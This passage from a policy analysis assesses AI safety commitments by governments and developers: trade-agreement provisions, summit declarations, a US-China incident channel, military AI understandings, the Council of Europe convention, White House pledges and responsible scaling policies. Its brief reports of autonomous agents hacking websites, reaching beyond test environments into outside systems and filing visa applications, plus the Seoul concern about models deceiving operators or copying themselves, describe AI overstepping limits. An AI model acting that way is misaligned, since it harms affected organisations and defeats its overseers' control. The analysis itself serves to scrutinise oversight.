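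The rest of the treaty may also explain some of the gain. A government that negotiates many digital provisions probably negotiated detailed chapters on services and investment at the same time. The model controls for whether an agreement exists, but not for the depth of those other chapters. Since every soft provision in the sample belongs to a binding treaty, the estimates cannot show the effect of a freestanding declaration.

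Checks on timing raise further doubts. The main results held in data at four-year intervals, but they lost statistical significance when the depth of agreements four years earlier was added to allow for delayed effects. A placebo test instead added the depth of agreements four years in the future, which should have no effect on present trade. The paper's text reports no effect, but its table shows a positive association between the future depth of hard provisions and present trade, significant at the 10 per cent level. Soft provisions narrowly miss that level. Companies may have acted in anticipation of the agreements, or governments may have signed deeper agreements with partners whose trade was already growing.

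The study's strongest evidence comes from another version of the model, which covers all industries and tests whether deeper provisions go with larger trade gains in industries that use more AI. This version can control for anything that affects trade between two countries equally across industries in a given year, such as better diplomatic relations. Both hard and soft depth were significant at the 1 per cent level. The study converts these results into gains of 12.5 to 13.5 per cent for hard provisions and about 8.5 per cent for soft ones. The conversion multiplies by 12.17, the average number of digital agreements per country, so it is unclear whether these percentages describe the effect of a single agreement. The finding that soft provisions go with more trade is therefore better supported than the claim that their effect is nearly as large as that of hard ones.

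As with Biffi's estimate of convergence, even a precise trade figure would not show that governments kept their promises. An agreement might encourage companies to trade more even if officials never met, and trade would fall if a government kept a promise on the responsible use of AI by blocking an unsafe product.

Testing compliance would require a record of what officials did after signing the agreement, such as how often they met, which standards they adopted and whether national rules changed as a result. Biffi could follow the dispute over Japanese food approvals because the joint committee's minutes showed what each side had raised. Negotiators could make the implementation of AI articles as easy to track by requiring a joint committee to publish its agenda and report each year on what the parties have done.

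## AI safety pledges between governments

Outside trade agreements, governments have made most of their promises about AI safety in summit declarations or in the summaries they publish after leaders meet. Hardly any of these promises are binding. Some only commit a government to attend another meeting, which ought to be easy to check. Others concern how armies use AI, which outsiders can see very little of.

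### Promises to meet

In November 2023, representatives of 28 countries and the EU met at Bletchley Park in England for the first international summit on AI safety. In the Bletchley Declaration, they recognised that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm and said they looked forward to meeting again in 2024. They kept this promise by meeting in Seoul in May 2024, and further summits followed in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The promise probably had little effect, because South Korea and France had already agreed to host the next two summits when the first one ended.

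In November 2023, President Biden and President Xi agreed that the United States and China would hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but held no second round before Biden left office.

China and the United States tried again in September 2026. China's commerce ministry said that officials had held a "first dialogue" on AI during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited Washington, where he and President Trump agreed to set up a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. They did not sign a joint text on AI, and the summit ended "without a formal AI agreement" (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

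Each government published its own account instead. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the White House, and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry:

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
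| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese foreign ministry kept "AI" in its account of the same summit, as did *Urgent* (2026) from Xinhua, the state news agency. Either China has ignored this part of the deal or it never thought it had agreed to use the term itself. Many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people. The White House uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the two governments' terms need not lead to different agendas. But a government could exploit the difference to avoid reporting a failure in an ordinary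 system.

The deadline is also unclear. "By November" could mean before the month began, while the Chinese wording allowed any day until the 30th. The Taiwanese news site UDN gave a third version in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reporting that the two sides had agreed to meet again in the last quarter of the year.

It is unclear whether the exchange took place. On 6 November, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who lead the dialogue, discussed the results of the summit by video. The official Chinese summary, Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), does not mention AI. UDN then reported that the governments had confirmed a meeting for 27 November. In a Caixin commentary on 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the November round as planned and proposed that the two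 countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

Neither government appears to have announced by early December that the meeting had happened. On 3 December, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) listed several recent military contacts between the two countries but no AI dialogue, though an article about defence might well leave it out.

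Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Either government could also claim that this conversation met the deadline, since neither account specified who had to attend the next "exchange" or how long it should last. The governments could remove this ambiguity with little effort by publishing a date and agenda.

### The incident channel

The incident channel could matter more than the meetings. OpenAI had acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asked what would happen if such agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how one government would convince the other that the intrusion was not deliberate.

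The channel does not seem to have been working by mid-November. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries were establishing it, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither side is known to have announced its opening since.

The U.S. and Chinese governments have not publicly defined what counts as an AI incident. Before the summit, American officials proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would handle communications on each side.

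A duty to notify can be much more precise. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of any test launch of a long-range ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and landing area. Each side could detect the other's launches, so it could tell when a notice was missing. An escaped AI agent may leave no sign that other governments can detect. If it stays on its developer's own network, even the government that should report it may not know about it.

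The channel might also fail when the two countries need it most. China suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two governments agreed in November 2023 to restore contact but have made little use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Their defence officials discussed crisis communication again in early November 2026. A memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished that month, partly because American officials disagreed about it, according to The Korea Times.

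Little suggests that either government meant to create a legal duty. Their accounts of the arrangement are separate and worded differently, and American officials have stressed its limits. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In The Straits Times, the Brookings Institution researcher Kyle Chan called an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

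### The thresholds promised at Seoul

In the Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024, 27 countries and the EU said they would work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which an advanced model would pose a severe risk unless its developer took adequate precautions. They aimed to develop proposals before the Paris summit, almost nine months later. China took part in the Seoul talks but did not sign the statement. Developers made separate commitments at the Seoul summit.

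One danger the ministers described was a model that could give meaningful help to a terrorist group trying to make chemical or biological weapons. Another was a model that could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving its operators or copying itself without permission.

Turning these descriptions into thresholds would have required governments to choose how much risk to accept. Suppose that 5 per cent of untrained people can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure using only the internet, and that 10 per cent can do so with a model's help. Governments would have to decide whether doubling the success rate makes the risk severe, or whether 10 per cent is still low enough to accept. They would also need to agree on the procedure, who runs the test and how much help participants may have. Each choice could determine whether a company may release its product without further safeguards.

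The governments published no joint thresholds before or during the Paris summit. About 60 countries endorsed the Paris statement, which dealt mainly with access to AI, its effects on work and its energy use. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry.

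Governments also commissioned a review of the science at Bletchley, and this promise did produce a result. A panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published its first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025. The panel assessed the evidence on weapons, loss of control and other risks, but it had no mandate to recommend policies, so the report could not supply the missing thresholds.

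The New Delhi summit in February 2026 did not provide them either. Its declaration had wider support than the earlier texts but focused on spreading the benefits of AI and on voluntary cooperation.

| Statement | Endorsed by | United States | China | Common risk thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Not promised |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Proposals intended before Paris |
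| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | No | Yes | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | None |

It is hard to accuse any single government of breaking the Seoul promise, because the ministers stated only an ambition and a government could say that it had worked on the question but failed to persuade the others. The collective failure is easy to see, however, because anyone can check whether a joint proposal exists.

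The promise lacked most of what helped other postponed commitments. Its deadline passed without consequence. The summits had no permanent secretariat to keep thresholds on the agenda, and each host chose its own priorities. The government institutes that test AI models formed an international network in 2024, but they concentrated on testing methods. Technical staff could not decide for their ministers how much risk to accept, because that is a political choice.

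The change of US administration also mattered. The Biden administration endorsed the Seoul statement, but the Trump administration, which took office three weeks before the Paris summit, was hostile to new AI rules. The other signatories could still have published proposals without the United States, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

The text with the broadest support in the table committed governments to little that they were not already willing to do, which fits the pattern Downs and his colleagues described. Unlike the ozone negotiators, who could build on growing scientific agreement, governments still have no common way to measure the AI capabilities that worry them.

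### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's written summary, both leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They set no date and no procedure for checking compliance, and did not say what human control requires.

The Lima statement probably changed little in American policy. The Defense Department had already declared in 2022 that a human would remain involved in every action critical to a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France had made similar declarations, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. The statement was therefore a more notable step for China, although it is not evidence that Chinese commanders had intended to let a machine decide.

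### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

Bessent announced a broader understanding on 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. He told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

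| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Use of nuclear weapons | Major military actions, perhaps all military decisions |
| Role of people | Control of the decision | Involvement |
| Public record | Written White House summary | Bessent's interview |
| Deadline or check | None | None |

Bessent's own words leave the scope of the understanding uncertain. A warship may carry a gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles because its crew could not react in time. That gun might violate the understanding if people must take part in "any" military decision, but probably does not if the rule covers only "major" actions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he also said in the same interview that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".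 Under that wording, a person might have to approve only the start of an operation and could leave the rest to software.

The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff (2026) cites Xinhua's report that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi's proposal contains no specific limit on weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* makes the same comparison using the Chinese foreign ministry's summary. China may have agreed in private to everything Bessent described, but its public statements would not oblige it to change any military system.

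The leaders did put other matters in writing. Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). China also signed a joint statement with the Netherlands that November supporting international governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations, as Elbalad News' *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports. That statement did not prohibit any use of AI, but other governments can cite it to the two signatories.

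An unwritten understanding may have been the most Trump and Xi could reach quickly. Like the American assurance about missiles in Turkey, it also lets each side describe the bargain differently at home. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that Trump said both he and Xi wanted regulations on AI. During the same trip, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

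### Why outsiders cannot check military promises

Suppose one country fires twenty missiles and destroys another's air base. Satellites may show the damage, and radar may show where the missiles came from. Neither can show whether an officer chose the target, approved a list that software had prepared, or did nothing while a machine acted. The evidence would be in command records and computer logs, which both countries keep secret because an enemy could use them to find weaknesses.

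Verification would require a definition of human involvement as well as access to the logs. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. If software recommends 200 targets and an officer approves them all in an hour, the officer spends an average of 18 seconds on each. The officer is involved, but the software may have made most of the decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war.

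TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In the earlier model, s (the chance that partners recognise a breach) and v (the chance that they observe the conduct) are both low for a promise like this. If each were 0.1 and the other numbers were the same as for the clear promise, the limit on temptation would fall from 4.86 to 0.09, because partners would almost never have grounds to punish anyone.

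Governments may still keep such a promise out of self-interest. A leader gains little by letting a machine start a nuclear war, so governments are probably not very tempted to break the Lima statement. The Shenzhen understanding could be harder to keep. Liao said that China's armed forces want AI to decide and act faster than their opponents, and any army that waits for a person to approve each step gives up some of that speed. Each side will be more tempted to stop waiting for approval if it suspects that the other already has.

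Outsiders also cannot tell whether the promises have had any effect. They would need to know what each army planned to automate before its president made the promise, and armies rarely publish such plans. If no machine ever launches a nuclear weapon, both governments will have complied with the Lima statement, but they might well have done the same without it.

### A binding treaty with a choice about companies

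The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted a treaty on AI on 17 May 2024, five days before ministers issued the Seoul statement. Countries outside Europe can join the treaty, called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The United States, Britain and the EU were among those that signed it when it opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and Canada and Japan signed the following February.

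The convention requires each party to ensure that its public authorities, and companies acting on their behalf, use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 3, each party must also address the risks created by other companies. It can either apply the convention's obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. Negotiators agreed to this compromise after the United States and some other countries resisted including private companies.

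The duty is binding even though its content varies between parties. One party might pass a law requiring every developer to assess its models for risks to human rights, while another might publish guidance and encourage companies to follow it. Both could claim to comply. Other parties could easily check the declarations, but would find it harder to show that a particular measure was not "appropriate".

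Some other duties also postpone the substantive decisions. Each party must assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, but it can fulfil this duty without banning anything. The convention does not cover national defence, so it would not apply to the military decisions that Trump and Xi discussed. It also largely exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, which limits what it can require while a developer is still training a model.

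Parties must report within two years of joining, and at intervals afterwards, on what they have done, and their representatives will discuss how the convention is working. This is more than the summit statements provide, but no court has automatic authority over disputes. Governments must settle them by negotiation or another peaceful means they choose.

Signatories must ratify the convention to become parties. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. It was still not in force at the end of 2025, more than a year after the first signatures. A signatory that has not ratified need not carry out the convention's obligations, but the law of treaties requires it to avoid acts that would defeat the convention's purpose unless it makes clear that it will not join. The Biden administration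 signed for the United States, but Kratsios's opposition to global governance makes ratification unlikely under Trump.

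## Pledges AI developers make to governments

Governments can also ask developers for promises directly, without a treaty or a new law. The White House did this in 2023 and again in 2026, and Britain and South Korea obtained commitments from companies in several countries at the Seoul summit in 2024. No court can enforce any of these pledges as they stand. Researchers have scored the 2023 commitments company by company, so they give the clearest evidence of whether developers keep their promises to governments.

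### Eight commitments to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, among them Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to:

- test their models for dangerous capabilities and other risks, using both their own staff and outsiders ("red-teaming");
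- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model;
- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities;
- develop ways to identify AI-generated audio and images;
- report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and safety;
- prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and threats to privacy;
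- use AI to help with major problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies pledged to start immediately and continue until regulations covered the same issues. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments remained in place. This is weak evidence that they are durable, because the White House had never created a way to monitor them.

The scope of the commitments was also uncertain. In July 2023 they covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4, so a company that never surpassed GPT-4 could have argued that it had promised nothing about the models it sold. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

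### From eight promises to thirty questions

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what each had published by 31 December 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a phrase from the original text that they could mark yes or no. A company's score is the share of indicators it satisfies.

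The four researchers accepted only material that the companies had released themselves, such as technical reports, policies and blog posts, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of the four independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. If the two disagreed, all four discussed the case and settled on a score.

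One indicator comes from a sentence in which the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with misuse and harmful content. The sentence does not define "empowering", so the researchers required a company's documents to identify such a team and to indicate that it had adequate resources, the authority to address risks, or both.

Google passed this indicator because its documents described trust and safety assessments before a launch and a full range of tools the team could use to block malicious users. This earned it one of 30 possible points, worth 3.3 percentage points, and brought its total to 23 points, or 76.7 per cent. If Google had done the same things without describing them, it would have scored 22 points, or 73.3 per cent, the same as Microsoft. Inflection was the only other company to pass. OpenAI failed this indicator but had the highest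 total score because it satisfied 25 of the other 29.

### High and low scores

The average score was 52 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent. Companies that signed earlier generally did better:

| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| Seven that signed in July 2023 | 69% |
| Eight that signed in September 2023 | 43% |
| Apple, which signed in July 2024 | 13% |

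The September figure is the average of the scores that Wang and colleagues list for each company, although their text gives 44.6 per cent. They doubt that extra time explains the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. They suggest that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments.

Inflection's result supports that explanation. The company signed in July but scored only 37 per cent, much like the companies that signed later. The other six July signatories averaged 74 per cent, and all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Signing early may therefore matter less than being a large developer that already has safety staff and publishes a lot. This resembles the pattern Downs and his colleagues described in treaties, where the parties that comply best are often those that have the least to change.

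The 16 companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17 per cent. Each company could earn one point for each of three indicators: cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two points each, Amazon and Google earned one each, and the other 11 companies earned none. Only Anthropic documented an insider threat programme.

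### What silence proves

A company that guards its weights carefully but publishes nothing about its security would have scored zero on this commitment, even though only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. It might have a good reason for saying nothing, since describing its defences could help a thief. The 17 per cent therefore measures what companies disclose about security, and their actual security could be much better.

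Wang and colleagues acknowledge all this but give several reasons for judging companies on disclosure. The companies publicised their promises widely and had spoken in favour of transparency. Each company also controls its own score, because it decides what to publish. No company met all three indicators on model weights, but each was met by at least one company, which suggests that the others could reveal more without endangering themselves.

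The last reason is persuasive for basic facts, such as whether an insider threat programme exists, but less so for details of how it works. The first reason is a good argument for including publication in the next set of commitments, because a public pledge reassures few people if they cannot tell whether the company kept it. But it does not make a company's silence a breach of the 2023 commitments.

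The method can also score companies too generously. The researchers did not check companies' own documents against outside evidence, so a false claim in one would earn a point. They also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with the commitment. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

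The highest average, 92 per cent, was for identifying AI-generated audio and images. But half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images, and the researchers gave these companies the full four points anyway, as many as Apple earned in total. A company with 11 points out of 30, including these four, scored 37 per cent. Without the indicators that did not apply to it, it would have had 7 out of 26, or 27 per cent. The researchers scored model weights more strictly, and companies that largely do not develop models could still score zero.

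Vague wording also made compliance hard to judge. Before discussion, the two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 judgments, or 76 per cent. About half of the final answers were yes, and two people answering yes at random half the time would have agreed on about 50 per cent. The scorers were therefore only about halfway between chance and complete agreement, despite using the same criteria. In the earlier model of compliance, *s* is the chance that others can recognise a breach, and this result suggests that *s* was low for many of the 2023 promises.

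### Compliance without a comparison

A high score does not show that a pledge changed a company's behavior. All 16 companies satisfied the indicator on reporting their models' capabilities, but companies have a commercial reason to advertise what their products can do. All 16 also passed the indicator on joining a forum for sharing information, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only Anthropic and OpenAI passed the harder indicator on sharing information with the government, which they did by signing memoranda that gave the institute access to their models.

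The study did not score companies that had refused or never received an invitation to sign, or the signatories as they were before July 2023. With both sets of scores, researchers could estimate the effect of signing. Suppose signatories' average score had risen from 35 to 52 per cent between mid-2023 and the end of 2024, while that of similar companies outside the scheme had risen from 30 to 42 per cent. Signing might then account for 5 points, the difference between the signatories' 17-point gain and the other companies' 12-point gain. This estimate would be too high if the companies that planned to improve were also the most eager to sign.

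Wang and colleagues recommend that governments make such commitments more precise, match them to each company's role in the industry, and let the public verify them. For example, a company might have to report after six months on what it had done about each promise. They would also like companies to say whether the commitments changed their conduct, which the paper's scores cannot measure.

### Safety frameworks promised at Seoul

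At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were more precise in one respect. Each developer was to publish a safety framework, its own policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework was to set the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable without precautions. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

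The companies had an easier task than the ministers at the same summit because each company could choose its own thresholds. About ten of the sixteen had published a framework by the Paris summit. The number depends on whether drafts count and how specific a document must be.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks before they made the Seoul commitments, so the commitments cannot have prompted those versions. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the days before the February 2025 Paris summit or as it opened, which suggests that the summit deadline at least affected their timing. xAI published a draft that month and said a revised version would follow within three months, but took until August. Mistral and Zhipu were among the companies that had published nothing comparable when the summit began. They faced no formal penalty, because the commitments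 did not provide for one.

It is harder to check whether a company follows its framework than whether it has published one. If a framework requires tests for cyberattack capabilities before each release, readers can't tell from it whether anyone ran the tests or acted on a bad result. The Seoul signatories also promised to be open about how they carried out their frameworks, except where information would increase risk or its commercial sensitivity outweighed its value to society. Each company judges that balance for itself.

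In March 2025, Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available to the public some weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Critics called this a breach of the promise, but the commitments set no date for reporting on each model, so Google could reply that it had kept the promise. Developers can also avoid breaking a framework by rewriting it, as several have done.

### The 2026 White House accord

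On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the six were the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond test environments, in some cases into other organisations' systems.

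The text takes up a single page and sets out four "layers of controls and audits", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*:

| Layer | What each company promises | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models in training and use, and ensure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Which results should stop a release |
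| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | The team's size and powers |
| External auditor or evaluator | To have an independent outsider assess the controls | Who qualifies and what they may see |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and ensure that problems are fixed | Whether anyone else sees the reports |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices, which left much of the accord's substance to be decided later. As signed, the accord named no auditor, set no deadline or penalty, and did not require the companies to publish findings. Business Standard also reports that the accord established no common testing method.

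Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". In Hollis's terms it is a political commitment. The signatories wrote that their companies "are committed to" the four layers whether or not the law requires them, and that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law one day. In June Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a move away from government examination and towards what Trump calls "self-policing".

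### The accord beside the 2023 commitments

All of the six companies except xAI had already signed the 2023 commitments. Those five scored from 50 per cent (Nvidia) to 83 per cent (OpenAI), averaging 71 per cent. The six are therefore mostly companies that disclose more than their peers, so a good record under the accord would be unsurprising even if the accord had no effect.

Each company promises to "empower" an internal team, a verb that the 2023 commitments also used and that Wang and colleagues had to define for themselves. Of the five returning companies, only Google had published enough to meet their definition. The new team has a clearer job, making sure that controls and monitoring work, but an outsider would still have to decide how much authority or money makes a team empowered.

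The external auditor is a more substantial addition. In 2023 companies promised to let outsiders test their models. Under the accord, an outsider also assesses whether the company's controls on those models work. An auditor could find that a company's monitoring system would miss an agent that broke out of its test environment, even if no agent has yet done so.

How much this adds depends on the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them favourably. It could also accept a narrow assignment that leaves out the main risks, and customers might mistake its report for an endorsement of the whole system. She recommends that assessors disclose commercial ties before starting work, use defined criteria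 and submit to independent quality reviews. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter qualifications could bring it business, but the omissions she describes are plain from the accord's text.

Judged by Wang and colleagues' recommendations, the accord is more focused than the 2023 commitments, since it deals only with how companies control their models. But it is hardly better tailored to individual companies. Nvidia, which mainly supplies chips, signed the same promises as the developers that use its chips. The public can expect even less information than under the 2023 commitments, which included a promise to report on capabilities and safety. If an auditor found serious faults and reported them to the board committee, as the accord provides, the company could keep its promise without telling its customers or the government.

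### What has happened since September

On 4 October 2026 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted its charter and asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on AI risk. The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

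Two days later Clayton said in a television interview that people "want to know the government is the cop on the beat". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the task force is considering mandatory incident reporting. Clayton referred to a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. The tests did not breach the accord because they came before it. But the four layers do not require companies to tell the government about such incidents, so a company that discovered another could comply by fixing the problem and informing its board.

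The accord gained its first dates on 3 December, when the task force met representatives of all six companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House statement on what they agreed:

| Step | Date | Strength of the wording | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" | The hiring, if the company names the auditor |
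| Announce a process for internal controls | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" | Whether an announcement appeared |
| Have minimum standards for internal controls in place | 31 January 2027 | "committed" | Little, unless the company publishes them |
| Have an independent board committee review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "will aim to" | Little, unless the company reports the meeting |

The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the companies must draft roadmaps on cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December. It also describes the board meetings as compulsory. The White House's own wording is softer, however, so a company whose committee first meets in March 2027 could say it had aimed for January.

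Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The meeting does make some breaches easier to recognise. From 1 January 2027, a company can be accused of being late to hire an auditor, which was not possible in October. The task force also gives the government a standing body that can ask about progress, which the 2023 commitments lacked.

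The dates do not define what counts as an audit, however. A company could hire a firm on 30 December to examine the access controls on one model and claim to have met the deadline. To outsiders, it might look no different from a company that gave its auditor access to every model in training. The companies have also not agreed to any penalty for missing a deadline. The most likely consequence is political, since a missed deadline would strengthen the case for the mandatory rules that Clayton has raised.

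No signatory appears to have named its auditor by early December, but this was not a breach because the first deadline was still weeks away. The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due in the first half of February 2027, soon after the last of the agreed dates. The task force could use the recommendations to report which companies had met their deadlines, but the companies would first have to show it what they had done.

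## Safety policies that developers write and revise themselves

The Seoul commitments asked developers to publish safety frameworks but left the contents to each company, and companies can rewrite their frameworks at any time. Some companies published frameworks with gaps and promised to fill them later. Anthropic dates every version of its policy, and xAI gave a deadline for revising its first draft, so outsiders can compare what the two companies promised with what they delivered.

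### How an if-then promise works

In September 2023 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, proposed that developers adopt "responsible scaling policies". METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy in which a developer specifies which capabilities it could handle safely with its current protections, and when continuing to train or release models would be too dangerous until those protections improved. METR thought that wide adoption would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe, but expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

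Anthropic (2023) had published the first such policy a week earlier. A later version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), shows its if-then form most clearly. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons of mass destruction, the policy required safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the model weights from theft by non-state actors. Anthropic also promised not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

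Under its policy, Anthropic would act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show through testing that the model was far enough below it.

The 2023 policy also addressed the danger that a model might cross a threshold between tests. Anthropic measured progress in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. It aimed to design tests that would give a warning at about a sixth of the dangerous level, and promised to repeat them after every fourfold increase. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, the warning should come at 100. A model that passed at 99 would face its next test at 396, still well short of 600. Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its changelog that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict the right margin with confidence.

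### Anthropic's promise to define the next level

In 2023 Anthropic could describe ASL-3 in detail but not the levels above it, so it postponed defining them. It said it would define the capabilities that called for ASL-4, and the tests to detect them, before training a model past the warning signs for ASL-3. It would define ASL-5 in the same way before training ASL-4 models.

This promise had a strong default, which was to stop training if a model came close to a level that Anthropic had not yet defined. Training could resume only once the company had defined the level and put its security measures in place. Failing to define the level would therefore have kept Anthropic from training its next model, whereas opponents of the WTO's services safeguard lost nothing when the talks failed. The weakness was that Anthropic could remove the default with only the approval of its own board, after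 consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who choose some of its directors.

| Version | What Anthropic promised or changed | What it had settled about ASL-4 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | To define ASL-4 capabilities and tests before training ASL-3 models | An early guess |
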